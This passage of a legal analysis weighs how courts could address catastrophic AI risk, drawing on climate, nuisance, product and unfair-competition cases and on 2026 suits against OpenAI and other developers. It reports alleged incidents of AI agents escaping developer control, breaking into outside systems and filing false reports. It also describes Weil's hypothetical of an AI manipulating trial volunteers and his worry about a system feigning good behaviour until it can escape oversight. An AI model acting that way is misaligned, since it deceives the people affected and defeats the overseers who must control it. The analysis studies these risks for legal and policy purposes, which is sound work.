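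In one of those cases, from 1988, a lemonade bottle exploded and partly blinded someone in one eye. Lliuya's side argued that Germany's highest civil court had accepted a risk below 0.1%. The Hamm judges replied that a drinks company repeats a small risk with every bottle it sells. A popular AI model looks more like the bottling plant than the lake, since a tiny chance of disaster in each conversation adds up over billions of them. However, the 0.14% figure already covers all the model's users, and the person injured by the bottle sued after the explosion.

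The residents also have a weaker link to the danger than Lliuya had. His 1% was the chance that water would reach his own house, while their 4.1% is the chance of an attack anywhere. Spread evenly over all Americans, the risk of death added by the model is about one in 3 million per person over 30 years.

Even 30 years is generous to the residents. The judges chose that period because they thought forecasts about the lake were reasonably reliable only that far ahead. Nobody can forecast AI that far ahead, and a developer may withdraw a model after two or three years. Over three years, the chance of an attack in Case B is about 0.4%. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, so the residents have a better argument for a longer period.

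The Hamm judges also stressed that the causal chain from RWE's power stations to the lake followed physical laws, with no third party intervening. In Case B, a third party has to decide to commit mass murder. This difference may not defeat the claim, because the judges added that even an indirect contributor can be responsible if it set the danger in motion, could control it and profited from it. A developer profits from its model and has considerable control over what the model will help users do.

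### Preventive injunctions in England and America

Common-law judges have long had to decide how much danger justifies an injunction. In the English case *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker feared that liquid from a heap of chemical waste upstream would one day leak into the river and ruin his paper. The judge refused an injunction because the danger was not imminent. The defendants might, with care, keep the liquid out of the river, and somebody might discover a way to make it harmless before it began to flow.

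An AI developer could make the same argument, that it will improve its safeguards before anyone can do serious damage or withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. This argument is reasonable for a model that runs only on the company's computers, provided the company watches for misuse, but weak for a model whose weights have been published.

Later English judges were more flexible. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), a man cut a track into a slope below a farmhouse, and the soil began to erode. The house might have stood for years, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages in place of an injunction. It held that the required probability of harm is not fixed, and that judges should aim for justice between the parties in all the circumstances.

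The American case that would help the residents most is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying hazardous chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the regulators' approval. Experts for the village warned that the ground could subside and release the chemicals. The state's supreme court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, holding that a court need not wait for a highly probable disaster to happen. In a separate opinion, Justice Ryan wrote that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

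Under Justice Ryan's approach, the residents could argue that the scale of the harm, 10,000 deaths, makes up for its low probability. They would still have to explain why a court should act on a 0.14% chance a year, when the village had identified a particular mine under a particular heap of chemicals. Their case would be stronger if they asked for an $8 million safeguard and left the developer free to release the model, because a mistaken order would then do less damage. But American federal judges would still want evidence that irreparable harm was likely, as they did in the navy sonar case.

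### Can a risk be an injury?

Courts have mostly refused to treat extra danger as an injury in itself, so the residents probably could not claim damages for it before an attack. In *Rothwell* (2007), asbestos had caused harmless changes in workers' lungs, and the workers were anxious about their higher risk of serious disease. The House of Lords held that neither the risk nor the anxiety gave them a claim in negligence.

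The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). A railway worker sued because his job had regularly covered him in asbestos dust. His experts put his added risk of dying from a related disease at 1% to 5%. The Court refused him damages for distress because he was still healthy, and it also refused him a lump sum for future medical checks. The residents' added risk of death is thousands of times smaller than his.

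Some state courts award the cost of regular medical checks, known as medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a landfill had contaminated a New Jersey community's drinking water. The state's supreme court let residents recover the cost of regular examinations, but not damages for an unquantified increase in their risk of disease.

California took a similar approach in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), after toxic waste reached families' wells. Its supreme court held that people can recover the cost of medical monitoring if their exposure makes it reasonably necessary, even if they will probably never fall ill. To recover for fear of cancer, they must usually show that they are more likely than not to develop it.

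These cases don't fit Case B well because the residents have not been exposed to anything harmful, and doctors cannot examine them for signs of a future attack. They are more useful in Case A. After an agent has been inside its network, a careful hospital will pay specialists to search for passwords the agent copied or hidden access it left behind. This search resembles a medical check after exposure to a poison, and the hospital should be able to claim its cost even if the specialists find nothing.

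### How AI risk differs from emissions

The table compares the two kinds of danger from a claimant's point of view.

| Feature | Greenhouse gas emissions | Frontier AI | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a court can measure | Tonnes added to a known stock | A probability that experts dispute | Developers |
| How harm arrives | Mostly gradually, and some is already visible | Possibly all at once | Developers, until it happens |
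| Scientific agreement | Strong on causes and on the broad scale of cuts | Serious harm is possible, but its likelihood is disputed | Developers |
| Route to harm | Warming, then many local effects | Misuse, accidents, theft or loss of control | Developers |
| Number of contributors | Millions of sources, with a few large producers | A handful of frontier developers | Claimants |
| Defendants' own warnings | Some companies disputed the science for years | Company leaders have warned of extinction | Claimants |
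| Control over the danger | Burning fuel releases carbon dioxide | Developers choose training, safeguards and access | Claimants |
| Benefits | Energy, which cleaner sources can increasingly supply | Many uses, some close to the dangerous ones | Depends on the order sought |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries | Companies can withdraw hosted models but not published weights | Depends on the release |

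Claimants' greatest difficulty is proving how likely the harm is. Lliuya lost over the probability of a rare flood even though engineers had measured the lake's volume, and AI claimants have no comparable measurements.

Suing before harm occurs is harder when the harm could be sudden. Rising seas erode land gradually, so past losses are evidence of future ones. An engineered pandemic might come without such warning, so AI claimants need evidence from smaller incidents. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems is useful evidence that containment can fail, but it reveals little about the chance of a biological attack.

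The Hamm judgment shows why the small number of developers helps claimants. If a court compares each contribution with the others, one of five companies that create a danger would struggle to argue that its share is insignificant. Developers' own warnings also make foreseeability easier to prove than it was against RWE, where the judges looked back to climate measurements from 1958 and a 1965 report to the US president. But those warnings do not establish how likely the harm is.

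Developers' control over design may be the claimants' greatest advantage. Weil points out that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards that try to separate good uses from bad ones. A court could therefore order a developer to block help with pathogens without taking the model away from everyone else. It could not order a similar fix from an oil company, which cannot remove the carbon from petrol. The contrast with guns and petrol has limits, though, because a biologist developing a vaccine may need some of the same answers as a terrorist.

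### Why damages after a catastrophe deter too little

If courts will not act before a disaster, the law has to rely on the fear of paying damages afterwards to keep developers careful. That fear stops growing once the damages would bankrupt the developer, as Ramakrishnan's example of the company with $5 billion in assets showed.

Insurance raises the amount available to victims, but every policy has a limit. Above that limit, neither the insurer nor a bankrupt company loses anything more if the disaster gets worse. Weil notes that a large enough catastrophe could leave no functioning court to hear the claims, and that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

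### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate the injured participants. Weil would add punitive damages, because a system that deceives people to complete its task might have done something far worse if it had waited for a better opportunity.

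In simplified form, the extra payment for each near miss is

D = U / n

where U is the part of a catastrophe's cost that the company could never pay, and n is the number of near misses that courts can expect for every catastrophe.

Suppose the attack in Case B would cost $100 billion and the developer has $5 billion, so the unpayable part, U, is $95 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $95 million in punitive damages for each near miss. The model adds four attacks in 10,000 years, so it would cause about 0.4 near misses a year, and the developer would pay an average of $38 million in punitive damages annually. That equals the expected annual harm that ordinary damages would leave uncompensated.

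If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the payment rises to $9.5 billion, which the company does not have. Even if it paid all $5 billion each time, its average cost would be only $20 million a year. Weil accepts this limit. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

Weil's proposal depends on two numbers that nobody knows. If a court assumed 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe when the true figure was 100, the developer would pay only a tenth of what it should. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better estimates, but a jury would have to decide before those estimates were ready.

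The proposal also gives developers a reason to hide near misses, or not to look for them. And the most dangerous system might never cause a near miss. Weil himself points out that a system with enough understanding of its situation could behave well until it was able to escape human control.

American law is another obstacle. California allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so most developers that had merely taken a bad risk would not have to pay them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. If the hospital in Case A had lost $2 million, an extra $95 million would be more than 47 times its loss.

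Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times larger than the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people outside the case. A legislature could replace the punitive damages with a public charge on dangerous near misses, but judges could not create that charge.

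### Whether insurers could make developers safer

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse cover until the company changes them. But insurance can also encourage harm by making companies less afraid of losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a net regulatory effect if the insurer's measures prevent more harm than the insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer.

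He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure people who are not customers. A company may lose sales if its product hurts its own users, but bystanders can't take their business elsewhere. He also thinks AI developers are competing too hard for customers, and are too confident in themselves, to take enough care without outside pressure.

Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or that taught clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout accepts that ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and that the market will probably not fix this without government help. He suggests requiring developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialist insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it alone owned, because the company would then be supervising itself.

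A jointly owned insurer could learn from every member's near misses, and each member would have a reason to object if another took reckless risks. But the members, all large AI companies, might prefer low premiums to strict inspections, and one disaster could exhaust the insurer's funds.

Nuclear power offers a precedent, because Congress capped operators' liability in 1957 and set up a system for paying victims. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the main aim of liability is compensation, but not if it is to make companies prevent disasters. A cap would be easier to defend if a regulator could also stop unsafe models, as nuclear regulators can with reactors.

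American securities law requires a company that registers shares for public sale to describe the main risks of investing in it, so Anthropic's share registration of November 2026 had to include a risk disclosure. Claimants can use such a disclosure as evidence that a company's directors knew of a danger. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is likely, because lawyers tend to list remote risks as well, since investors can sue if the company leaves out a material one. Shareholders could claim for their losses if a disclosure was misleading, but the residents in Case B could not use securities law to obtain a safeguard.

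## Nuisance and unfair competition suits against AI developers

Two kinds of American legal claim don't require a plaintiff to prove every element of negligence. In a public nuisance suit, an official argues that the defendant has created a condition that endangers a whole community. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff challenge a company's business practices and ask a judge to stop them. Florida has sued OpenAI on ten claims, including public nuisance, and four nonprofits have sued five developers under the California law. By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of either suit.

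### What a public nuisance claim requires

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything harmful to health. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole neighbourhood or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable, which usually means the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant helped cause the condition. A judge can then order the defendant to remove the hazard or pay for its removal.

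An official who sued over Case B would have to show that the danger was substantial, and an added risk of only 0.04 percentage points a year would weaken her argument. She would not have to say who the victims of an attack would be.

A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a different way from everyone else. The traditional example is an obstruction in a road. Drivers who lose time on a detour cannot sue, but a cyclist who rides into the obstruction at night and breaks her arm can. The residents in Case B are like the delayed drivers, because an attack threatens all of them in the same way. The hospital in Case A is more like the cyclist.

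State courts disagree about whether a company can create a public nuisance by selling a product. In 2006 a Rhode Island jury found three former makers of lead paint liable for poisoning children, and the state proposed a clean-up costing about $2.4 billion. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2008. It held that a public right concerns something people share, such as air, water or a highway, and that paint inside separate homes does not qualify. The court also found that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm.

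A California appeal court reached the opposite result in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a suit by ten cities and counties. The judges held the companies liable based on evidence that they had advertised lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. Merely selling the paint would not have made them liable. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. The appeal court limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

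Opioid cases have divided courts in a similar way. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product and that the company had no control over how people used its drugs. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, and Walgreens later settled for $230 million. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court held that a state product liability statute had abolished such nuisance claims, which undid a $650 million judgment against three pharmacy chains.

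Plaintiffs can more easily show control when they sue an AI developer than when they sue a paint maker or an oil company like those Boulder has sued for nuisance. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model overnight, whereas paint makers and oil companies lose control of their products when they sell them. Plaintiffs lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights.

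*ConAgra* is harder to apply to Case B because the danger of lead paint came from the use the companies had advertised. No developer advertises its model for designing pathogens. The precedent fits better if an agent breaks into someone's computers while doing the kind of job its developer sells it for.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Despite the law's name, the plaintiff does not have to be a competitor.

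Under California's unfair competition law, a practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and plaintiffs can often base a claim on a law they could not enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group sue a retailer for selling cigarettes to minors, although the group could not have enforced the criminal statute. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff might base a claim on SB 53 when a developer breaks its own safety framework. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and courts have not settled the question.

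The meaning of "unfair" is less clear, because appeal courts apply different tests in consumer cases and the state's supreme court has not chosen between them. Some judges weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others ask whether it offends a policy that the plaintiff can find in a particular statute, regulation or constitutional provision. Under a third test, borrowed from federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In Case B, weighing harm against usefulness would lead to the same dispute over figures as the Hand formula. The federal test fits badly because most victims of an attack would be bystanders rather than consumers.

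Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show they lost money or property because of the practice. The loss can be very small, as the California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled as American-made. But the residents in Case B have lost nothing yet, so they could not sue under this law.

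An organisation can avoid this problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association challenged an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if the organisation spends it countering a practice that threatens a mission it already had, but that time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. This is much more generous than the rule in *Clapper*, where the federal Supreme Court refused to let people create standing by paying for precautions.

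The remedies are narrow. A judge, sitting without a jury, can order a company to stop a practice and return money it took from people. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages, so the law would add little to the hospital's claim for compensation in Case A. Only public officials can seek civil penalties, which are at most $2,500 per violation. The law could still help someone seeking to prevent future harm, because a judge may also restrain a company that only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition.

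California judges sometimes decline to use this power when a case would require them to make complicated economic policy. AI developers would cite *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), in which an appeals court refused to decide whether a health insurer's way of paying doctors was unfair, because that would have required it to examine the finances of the whole industry.

### An individual's suit in Hawaii

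Tamlyn Hunt, a philosophy and neuroscience scholar in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court there in 2025, after spending two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he lists his claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. He wanted a temporary order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had called for. One was to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, which OpenAI had earlier committed to do.

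Hunt sensibly used OpenAI's own promises to avoid asking a judge to invent a safety standard, much as the Dutch state's abandoned 30% target had helped Urgenda. But he had difficulty showing that he himself had been injured. He wrote about lost jobs, the misuse of Hawaiian culture and the possible end of the world, all of which affect other people as much as him. That is a problem both for standing in federal court and under the special-injury rule for nuisance. OpenAI also argued that the case raised a "political question" for Congress and the president. The suit did not lead to the pause Hunt wanted, and ChatGPT stayed available in Hawaii.

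### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

A state has neither of those problems with standing. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Four rely on the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and one of those four also draws on a federal statute on children's online privacy. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida brings all ten claims against OpenAI and all but the fraud claim against Altman personally.

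Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on murder, encouraged suicide and made children dependent on it while OpenAI advertised it as safe. It also alleges that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. No court has found any of this to be true. The complaint refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support, according to Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

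Florida asks the court to find that the defendants breached "their duty of care to Florida consumers". It alleges that they assumed this duty voluntarily, as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the state. Florida law offers a simpler basis for the duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about a worker whose trenching machine struck an underground cable, the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone who creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it.

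Such a finding would be the clearest statement yet that an AI developer had broken a duty of care, but its legal effect would be limited. It would cover consumers, so it would not help the residents in Case B, who fear an attack by someone else. Florida courts also generally let only the parties to a case rely on its findings later, so an injured ChatGPT user would have to prove the breach again.

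In June the state also asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders on children's data and on how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's risks. It did not explicitly ask the judge to restrict the development of new models.

OpenAI moved Florida's negligence suit to federal court for reasons Florida called "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge held that borrowing a federal statute did not turn Florida's consumer claims into federal ones. Other attorneys general can borrow federal statutes in the same way with less fear of ending up in federal court.

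After the case returned to Highlands County, the state of Florida asked for much more. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the state's 28 September motion for a temporary injunction, which would last until the court decides the case. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and restrict features that make the chatbot seem human or keep users talking. The state cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside systems or tried to. It also points out that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by publicly calling for limits on themselves.

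Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported on 13 November that Florida's motion was still pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The company also said it wanted policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company".

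The pause could help OpenAI as Shell's announced cuts helped Shell, by leaving the judge with less to prevent. Florida can answer that a company may end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. The state also has an advantage over ordinary plaintiffs, who have to prove irreparable harm, because Florida appeal courts have presumed it when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its laws.

The request to restrict new models has a weaker connection to the rest of the case. A temporary injunction protects the claims in a lawsuit until trial, and Florida's complaint is mainly about how OpenAI designed and sold an existing chatbot. A judge could accept all the claims about misleading advertisements and still see no reason to restrict research on a model that nobody in Florida has used. Florida could reduce this problem by amending its complaint to cover the escaped agents.

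OpenAI can also cite *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County wanted gunmakers to redesign their weapons. A Florida appeal court rejected the public nuisance claim as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. Florida trial judges must follow that decision unless another of the state's appeal courts has disagreed. Florida's best reply is that a gunmaker has no control over a gun after selling it, whereas OpenAI continues to run ChatGPT.

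The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want financial penalties and a court order that, according to Claims Journal, would bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge would need more technical help to enforce this order than to enforce a ban on advertising to children, because the judge would have to decide what alignment with human values means and how a company proves it.

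### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

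Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They add that several developers were later reported to be investigating thousands of other cases in which models had acted without human control. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them.

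The plaintiffs take much of their evidence of danger from the defendants. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a share registration document filed two days before the suit, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

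Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- working towards superintelligence, or towards AI that matches people at most mental tasks
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
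- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

Meta declined to comment on the day of the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no response in court and no ruling by 13 November. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first answers are not due before mid-December.

### How the nonprofits' case might fare

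The plaintiffs chose a claim that does not require them to prove a duty of care. They must still show that the companies broke a law or engaged in a practice that a judge will find unfair. No statute prohibits companies from developing superintelligence or letting AI systems improve themselves, so the plaintiffs will probably have to rely on unfairness or nuisance to challenge those practices.

The nonprofits allege that the companies' practices amount to a public nuisance. California defines public nuisance by statute, and a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on a violation of another statute. If a judge allows this, the nonprofits could use nuisance law without showing the special injury that private plaintiffs normally must show. The developers will object that this defeats the purpose of the special-injury rule. *Stop Youth Addiction* supports the nonprofits, although it predates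 Proposition 64, which tightened the rules on who can sue.

The hacking allegations are the closest to existing law, but California's main computer crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. A company has a good defence if nobody there knew what its agent was doing. That defence gets weaker with each incident, because a company that keeps deploying similar agents after several break-ins can hardly say it did not expect another.

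The nonprofits have a fairly strong case for standing. Swenson reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models, and this claim closely follows the *Aetna* decision. They will have to show what they spent, and that they did not spend it on preparing the lawsuit. A consumer group with many other campaigns, such as Public Citizen, may find that easier than the Alliance for Secure AI, because the developers could say that the Alliance was only doing its normal work.

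Causation is likely to divide the defendants. The complaint's first paragraph names four break-ins and false reports after the July escape. All four involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the news reports it cites. Google, Meta and SpaceX will each demand evidence about their own practices. They can rely on *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), in which California cities and counties sued gun companies for nuisance and unfair competition. The plaintiffs lost before trial because they had no evidence that the companies' sales practices had put guns into criminals' hands.

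Past incidents also provide little evidence about the future harm the plaintiffs fear most. The plaintiffs use executives' warnings to fill this gap, but some warnings are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Hunt, who also quoted it against the company, admits Altman was probably joking. The complaint also quotes Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, who compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Anthropic's registration document is better evidence because the company wrote it for investors and regulators.

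Even a sincere estimate may not measure the risk a court needs to assess. Amodei's 25% estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole. A judge who accepted it would still not know how much of that risk comes from Anthropic's next model, or how much of it an injunction would remove.

Suing five developers together weakens the substitution argument because none could say that the other four would carry on, though foreign developers and smaller American ones still could carry on. A joint order would also spare the companies a legal risk, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of making such an agreement.

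The weakest part of the case is the plaintiffs' request for a ban on all new models. The incidents they describe are evidence of poor containment and badly supervised agents, and would support an order to fix those problems. A ban would also stop work unrelated to agents or pathogens, and a judge who had to weigh harm against usefulness would count that loss against the plaintiffs. They would have a better chance if they asked, as an alternative, for independent tests before the companies gave new agents access to the internet.

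## What courts have ordered and what they could order of an AI developer

A court can declare that a developer broke the law, make it pay damages, order it to disclose information or revise a plan, or set it a numerical target. The most drastic order would be the ban on new models that the four nonprofits want. Each of these orders leaves the developer fewer decisions than the one before. The more restrictive orders are not always more expensive, since damages could bankrupt a company that a disclosure order would hardly affect.

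| Remedy | Climate case | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Found a violation and left Switzerland to choose its measures |
| Damages or costs | *Lliuya v RWE* | Accepted that a large emitter could be liable, but awarded nothing |
| Disclosure or a revised plan | TotalEnergies | Ordered the company to add its customers' emissions to its plan |
| Numerical target | *Urgenda* and Shell | Upheld a target for the state and threw out one for the company |
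| Ban | TotalEnergies | Declined to stop new oil and gas projects |

Judges have issued bolder orders to states than to companies. The order to TotalEnergies is the strictest still in force against a company in these cases.

### The TotalEnergies judgment

France passed its Duty of Vigilance Law in 2017, four years after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. Several of the workshops inside had made clothes for international brands. The law requires very large French companies to publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The plan must include a map of the risks to people and the environment, checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a way for people to report risks, and a system for monitoring the results. If a company ignores a formal notice for three months, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to order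 it to comply.

Four NGOs and the City of Paris asked the court to make TotalEnergies improve its plan and cut its oil production, or the emissions linked to it, by 37% between 2010 and 2030, with a 25% cut for gas. They also wanted the company to stop developing new fields and to pay a penalty of 0.01% of its annual turnover, roughly $20 million, for each day it was late.

TotalEnergies' plan covered the 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that its own operations emitted in 2024, but not the 342 million tonnes from its customers. The company argued that climate change was a global problem and belonged in its sustainability reports, and that it could not control how customers used their fuel.

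The Paris Court of Justice (2026) rejected both arguments on 25 June. It gave the word "environment" its broadest meaning, partly because members of parliament had mentioned the 2015 Paris climate conference when debating the law. It then asked whether customers' emissions "result" from the company's activities, as the law requires. The judges reasoned that companies extract oil to sell it and that somebody will inevitably burn it. They quoted the UK Supreme Court's 2024 *Finch* ruling, which held that the operators of an oil site control these emissions, since there would be none if they left the oil in the ground.

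TotalEnergies had also reported its Scope 3 emissions since 2016 and acknowledged that its investments affected those emissions. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) warns other companies that the judges relied on these disclosures to find that TotalEnergies could feasibly manage the emissions.

The court gave TotalEnergies six months from formal service of the judgment to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them. It did not specify which risks the company must list, and it imposed no daily penalty.

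The court refused to set targets or stop projects because the law leaves the choice of measures to the company. A judge can check that the plan contains reasonable, concrete measures that fit the risks, and that the company carries them out, but cannot write them. The judges added that the 1.5°C limit is a goal that states set in the Paris Agreement, so they did not consider whether scientists agree on a percentage emissions cut for one company, the question that decided the Shell appeal.

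The court postponed its decision on whether the new measures are good enough. It also postponed a claim under Article 1252 of the French Civil Code, which lets judges order reasonable steps to prevent ecological damage. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) emphasises that this claim is still pending. It may be the claimants' best chance of a stronger order, because Article 1252 lets judges order specific measures and the vigilance law does not.

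The case returns to court on 21 January 2027. Columbia Law School describes two possible outcomes. The judges might check only whether the new measures satisfy the statute, or they might find that they cannot judge the measures without comparing them with international climate pathways, which would bring them close to setting a target. Columbia expects an answer in January, but a ruling will probably take longer because the hearing is before the pre-trial judge, who prepares the case.

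### Who won

Both sides claimed victory. On the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had not restricted its projects or production. In their statement, *TotalEnergies found liable for failing to fulfil its climate vigilance obligations* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026), the claimants celebrated a duty that covers nearly 90% of the company's carbon footprint. The court accepted the claimants' legal principle but made no order that would have cost the company much money.

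On 27 July TotalEnergies (2026) announced an appeal, which does not suspend the order. The company argues, as the public prosecutor did, that climate change falls outside the law. It also objects to making energy, defence, aeronautics and car companies control how customers use their products, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *TotalEnergies to Appeal French Court Decision Ordering it to Adapt its Business*.

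An AI developer could raise the same objection. It would have a weaker argument about control than TotalEnergies, at least for a model it runs itself, but a stronger one about inevitability, because nearly every barrel of oil is burned while hardly any AI customers use a model to plan an attack. The Paris judges relied on both points, so their reasoning does not apply straightforwardly to Case B.

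The order's practical value depends on what TotalEnergies writes. The company said it would draw on its sustainability report, which already describes how it helps customers reduce emissions. If the court accepts that, the main result of more than six years of litigation will be that the company repeats existing text in another document.

### Whether due diligence laws reach AI developers

The French law does not currently apply to any of the leading frontier developers. It covers companies based in France that have had at least 5,000 employees in the company and its French subsidiaries, or 10,000 worldwide, for two years running. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, employs far fewer people. A French subsidiary of an American developer could in theory be large enough, but its plan would cover only itself, the companies it controls and its regular suppliers, not its parent's decisions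 about training.

After amendments in 2026, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. It also covers companies from outside the EU whose turnover inside it exceeds €1.5 billion, however few people they employ. Google and Meta earn many times that. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered if their EU turnover exceeds the threshold when companies have to start complying, in July 2029.

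Covered companies must look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chain. In Case A, the failed test was part of the developer's own operations. Case B is more doubtful because the directive covers the distribution of a product but does not mention its use by customers. MLex's *TotalEnergies appeals ruling over downstream emissions under French due-diligence law* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies already reads the directive this way. The residents would cite the Paris court's reasoning that harm from a product's use can result from the seller's own activities.

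Even if the residents were right, they might not be able to sue. The 2026 amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so claims for compensation depend on national law. People can report their concerns to a national regulator, which can fine a company and order it to comply. A regulator with technical staff could be more useful than a judge to claimants who want a safeguard, provided the regulator agrees to act.

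### Orders aimed at public decisions

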